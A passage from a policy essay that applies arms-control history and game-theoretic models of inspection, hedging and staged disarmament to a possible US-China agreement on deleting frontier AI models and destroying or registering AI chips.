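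In his study of disarmament, Ritchie gives the example of the safeguards that President Bill Clinton attached to his support for a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1995. The United States would maintain its weapons laboratories and a basic ability to resume testing. If officials could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty. These conditions did not satisfy the Senate, which voted the treaty down in 1999.

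Ford thinks such hedges have made disarmament easier. While the United States was dismantling thousands of warheads after the Cold War, it kept a modest reserve of retired warheads intact in case relations with Russia suddenly worsened.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* offers only thin evidence from its six cases that flexible agreements last longer. The one agreement it counts as still working fairly well is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no formal inspection system and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret weapons programme. The INF Treaty required much more destruction than New START and lasted about twice as long. The comparison also measures how long agreements last, whereas front-loading is meant to achieve something that remains after an agreement ends. The paper's argument about what governments will sign is more convincing. Pavel Podvig, a specialist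 on Russian nuclear forces interviewed for the study, says limits on plutonium production succeeded because neither side needed more plutonium.

There is also a theoretical case for letting both sides keep some ability to rearm, which can support deeper cuts. In an extension of their model, Lockwood and Thomas let each state undo a small percentage of its cooperation. This makes cheating more tempting, but it also lets the other side respond by rearming a little, and the second effect is stronger.

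When an agreement puts irreversible steps early, a closed factory is a safer hedge than retired missiles in a warehouse, because restarting production takes longer than redeploying missiles and so gives rivals more time to respond. Negotiators who have to allow some hedging would do better to allow slow hedges like the factory, in similar amounts on both sides.

### What inspectors reveal

Before either side destroys anything, each must usually tell the other what it has. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but they may also show the inspecting state how to attack. In their model, a state keeps to a deal if

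chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming.

A secret weapons programme can be exposed if the other side detects the work or if the new weapons succeed and become obvious. Suppose the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given period, and spies and satellites would detect an unfinished one 20 per cent of the time. The chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 28 per cent. If inspectors raised the detection rate to 80 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise to 82 per cent, and a much smaller reward would persuade the state to comply. But if inspections weakened the state's defences too much, the other side might break the deal to exploit the advantage. Where no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, no agreement is possible.

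Coe and Vaynman apply this to three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count reliably from outside.

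Disclosure is itself irreversible. A state that leaves an agreement can expel the inspectors, but their government keeps what they learned. If A hands over a full list of its sites and B then refuses to do the same, A is exposed before it has destroyed any weapons.

### Unequal rivals in AI

Governments are still far from negotiating any of this for AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. A Carnegie Endowment analysis in July recommended modest goals. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, told readers not to expect a treaty from the session planned for September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* warns that the Chinese government would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it is sceptical of.

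If the talks ever turned to deleting models, the leading country would have more to lose. Suppose that A is six months ahead of B, roughly the American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, and the two agree to delete every model better than the best one B had a year ago. B would lose 12 months of progress and A would lose 18, which would erase A's lead. Scher and colleagues list the end of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

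B has reason to worry too. A's engineers have already built the better model once and may have more chips, so A could probably retrain sooner if the agreement collapsed. Since A gives up more when the models are deleted but B is in greater danger afterwards, each government could sincerely believe that it had made the larger sacrifice.

Rivals would also struggle to agree on what counts as an equal step. Negotiators can trade away one missile for another of similar range, but AI models are harder to compare. One country's best model may be stronger at writing software and the other's at designing proteins, and anyone combining these abilities into a single score has to decide how much each one matters. Training compute is easier to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities.

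A developer cannot give up a model in small portions, because deleting a tenth of the weights either ruins the model or leaves something its owner can repair. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies rivals who take turns permanently renouncing options. It proves that if each can renounce only whole options, it is computationally hard to work out which outcomes the two can reach. A follow-up, *Disarmament Games with Resource*, finds that all desirable outcomes become possible if the rivals can give up their resources in fractions. That approach suits chips much better than models. For models, the safest course is probably for both sides to delete at the same time, with inspectors from each country in the other's data centres, so that neither is exposed for longer than the deletion takes.

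Chips are numerous and can be counted in a rough common unit, the H100-equivalent, but the two countries start from very different totals. Epoch AI estimates that around the end of 2025, five American companies had about 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies had about 1.2 million. The rule for deciding how many chips each country destroys would therefore matter a great deal.

| Rule | American companies keep | Chinese companies keep |
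|---|---|---|
| Each side destroys one million | 9.7 million | 0.2 million |
| Each side destroys half | 5.3 million | 0.6 million |
| Each side keeps at most one million | 1 million | 1 million |

The United States would probably prefer cuts of equal number, while China would probably prefer a common ceiling. Cuts of equal percentage, as in the chemical weapons timetable, fall between the two but would preserve an American advantage of about nine to one. Under a common ceiling, the United States would have to go first and destroy more than nine million H100-equivalents before reaching China's starting level.

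### Ten days, then thirty

A version of Scher and colleagues' draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests possible stages for bringing chips under control. States would have ten days to declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the next 30 days to do the same for those with more than 10,000. Smaller groups of chips would follow. These stages are for gathering chips into monitored sites, but states could destroy chips in the same order.

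Starting with the largest sites covers a lot of computing power quickly. The 86 data centres that Epoch AI tracks hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, an average of roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents each. The first ten days might therefore cover more than a third of the world's total, whereas the chemical weapons timetable required only 1 per cent in three years. The largest sites are also the easiest for intelligence services to find, so each side could check the other's declaration from the start.

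The disadvantage is that owners of smaller sites have longer to act. A data centre with 90,000 H100-equivalents would fall just below the first threshold and could stay outside the system for 40 days. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in that time, around 300 times the limit they propose for a training run. Its owner could also move chips elsewhere before the 40 days ended. According to the notes on the website, stages may give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

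A state could do less harm during the delay if it had to declare everything at the start and only the destruction happened in stages. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Declared weapons must stay in storage until they are destroyed, and inspectors promptly count them and can seal them during the inventory. An AI agreement could likewise require both sides to register all their chips on the first day and stop moving them, then destroy them in stages, starting with those at the largest sites.

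Such a register would be hard to negotiate, because each government would be showing its rival where its computing power is before either had given anything up. Scher and colleagues suggest that intelligence services learn what they can about the other side's chips before the agreement takes effect. A government gives away less by declaring what its rival already knows. Very large data centres are visible from outside, as warships were in the 1920s, so governments could exchange those locations first with little risk to their security. Agreeing on the smaller sites would be much harder, because neither side can count them from outside.
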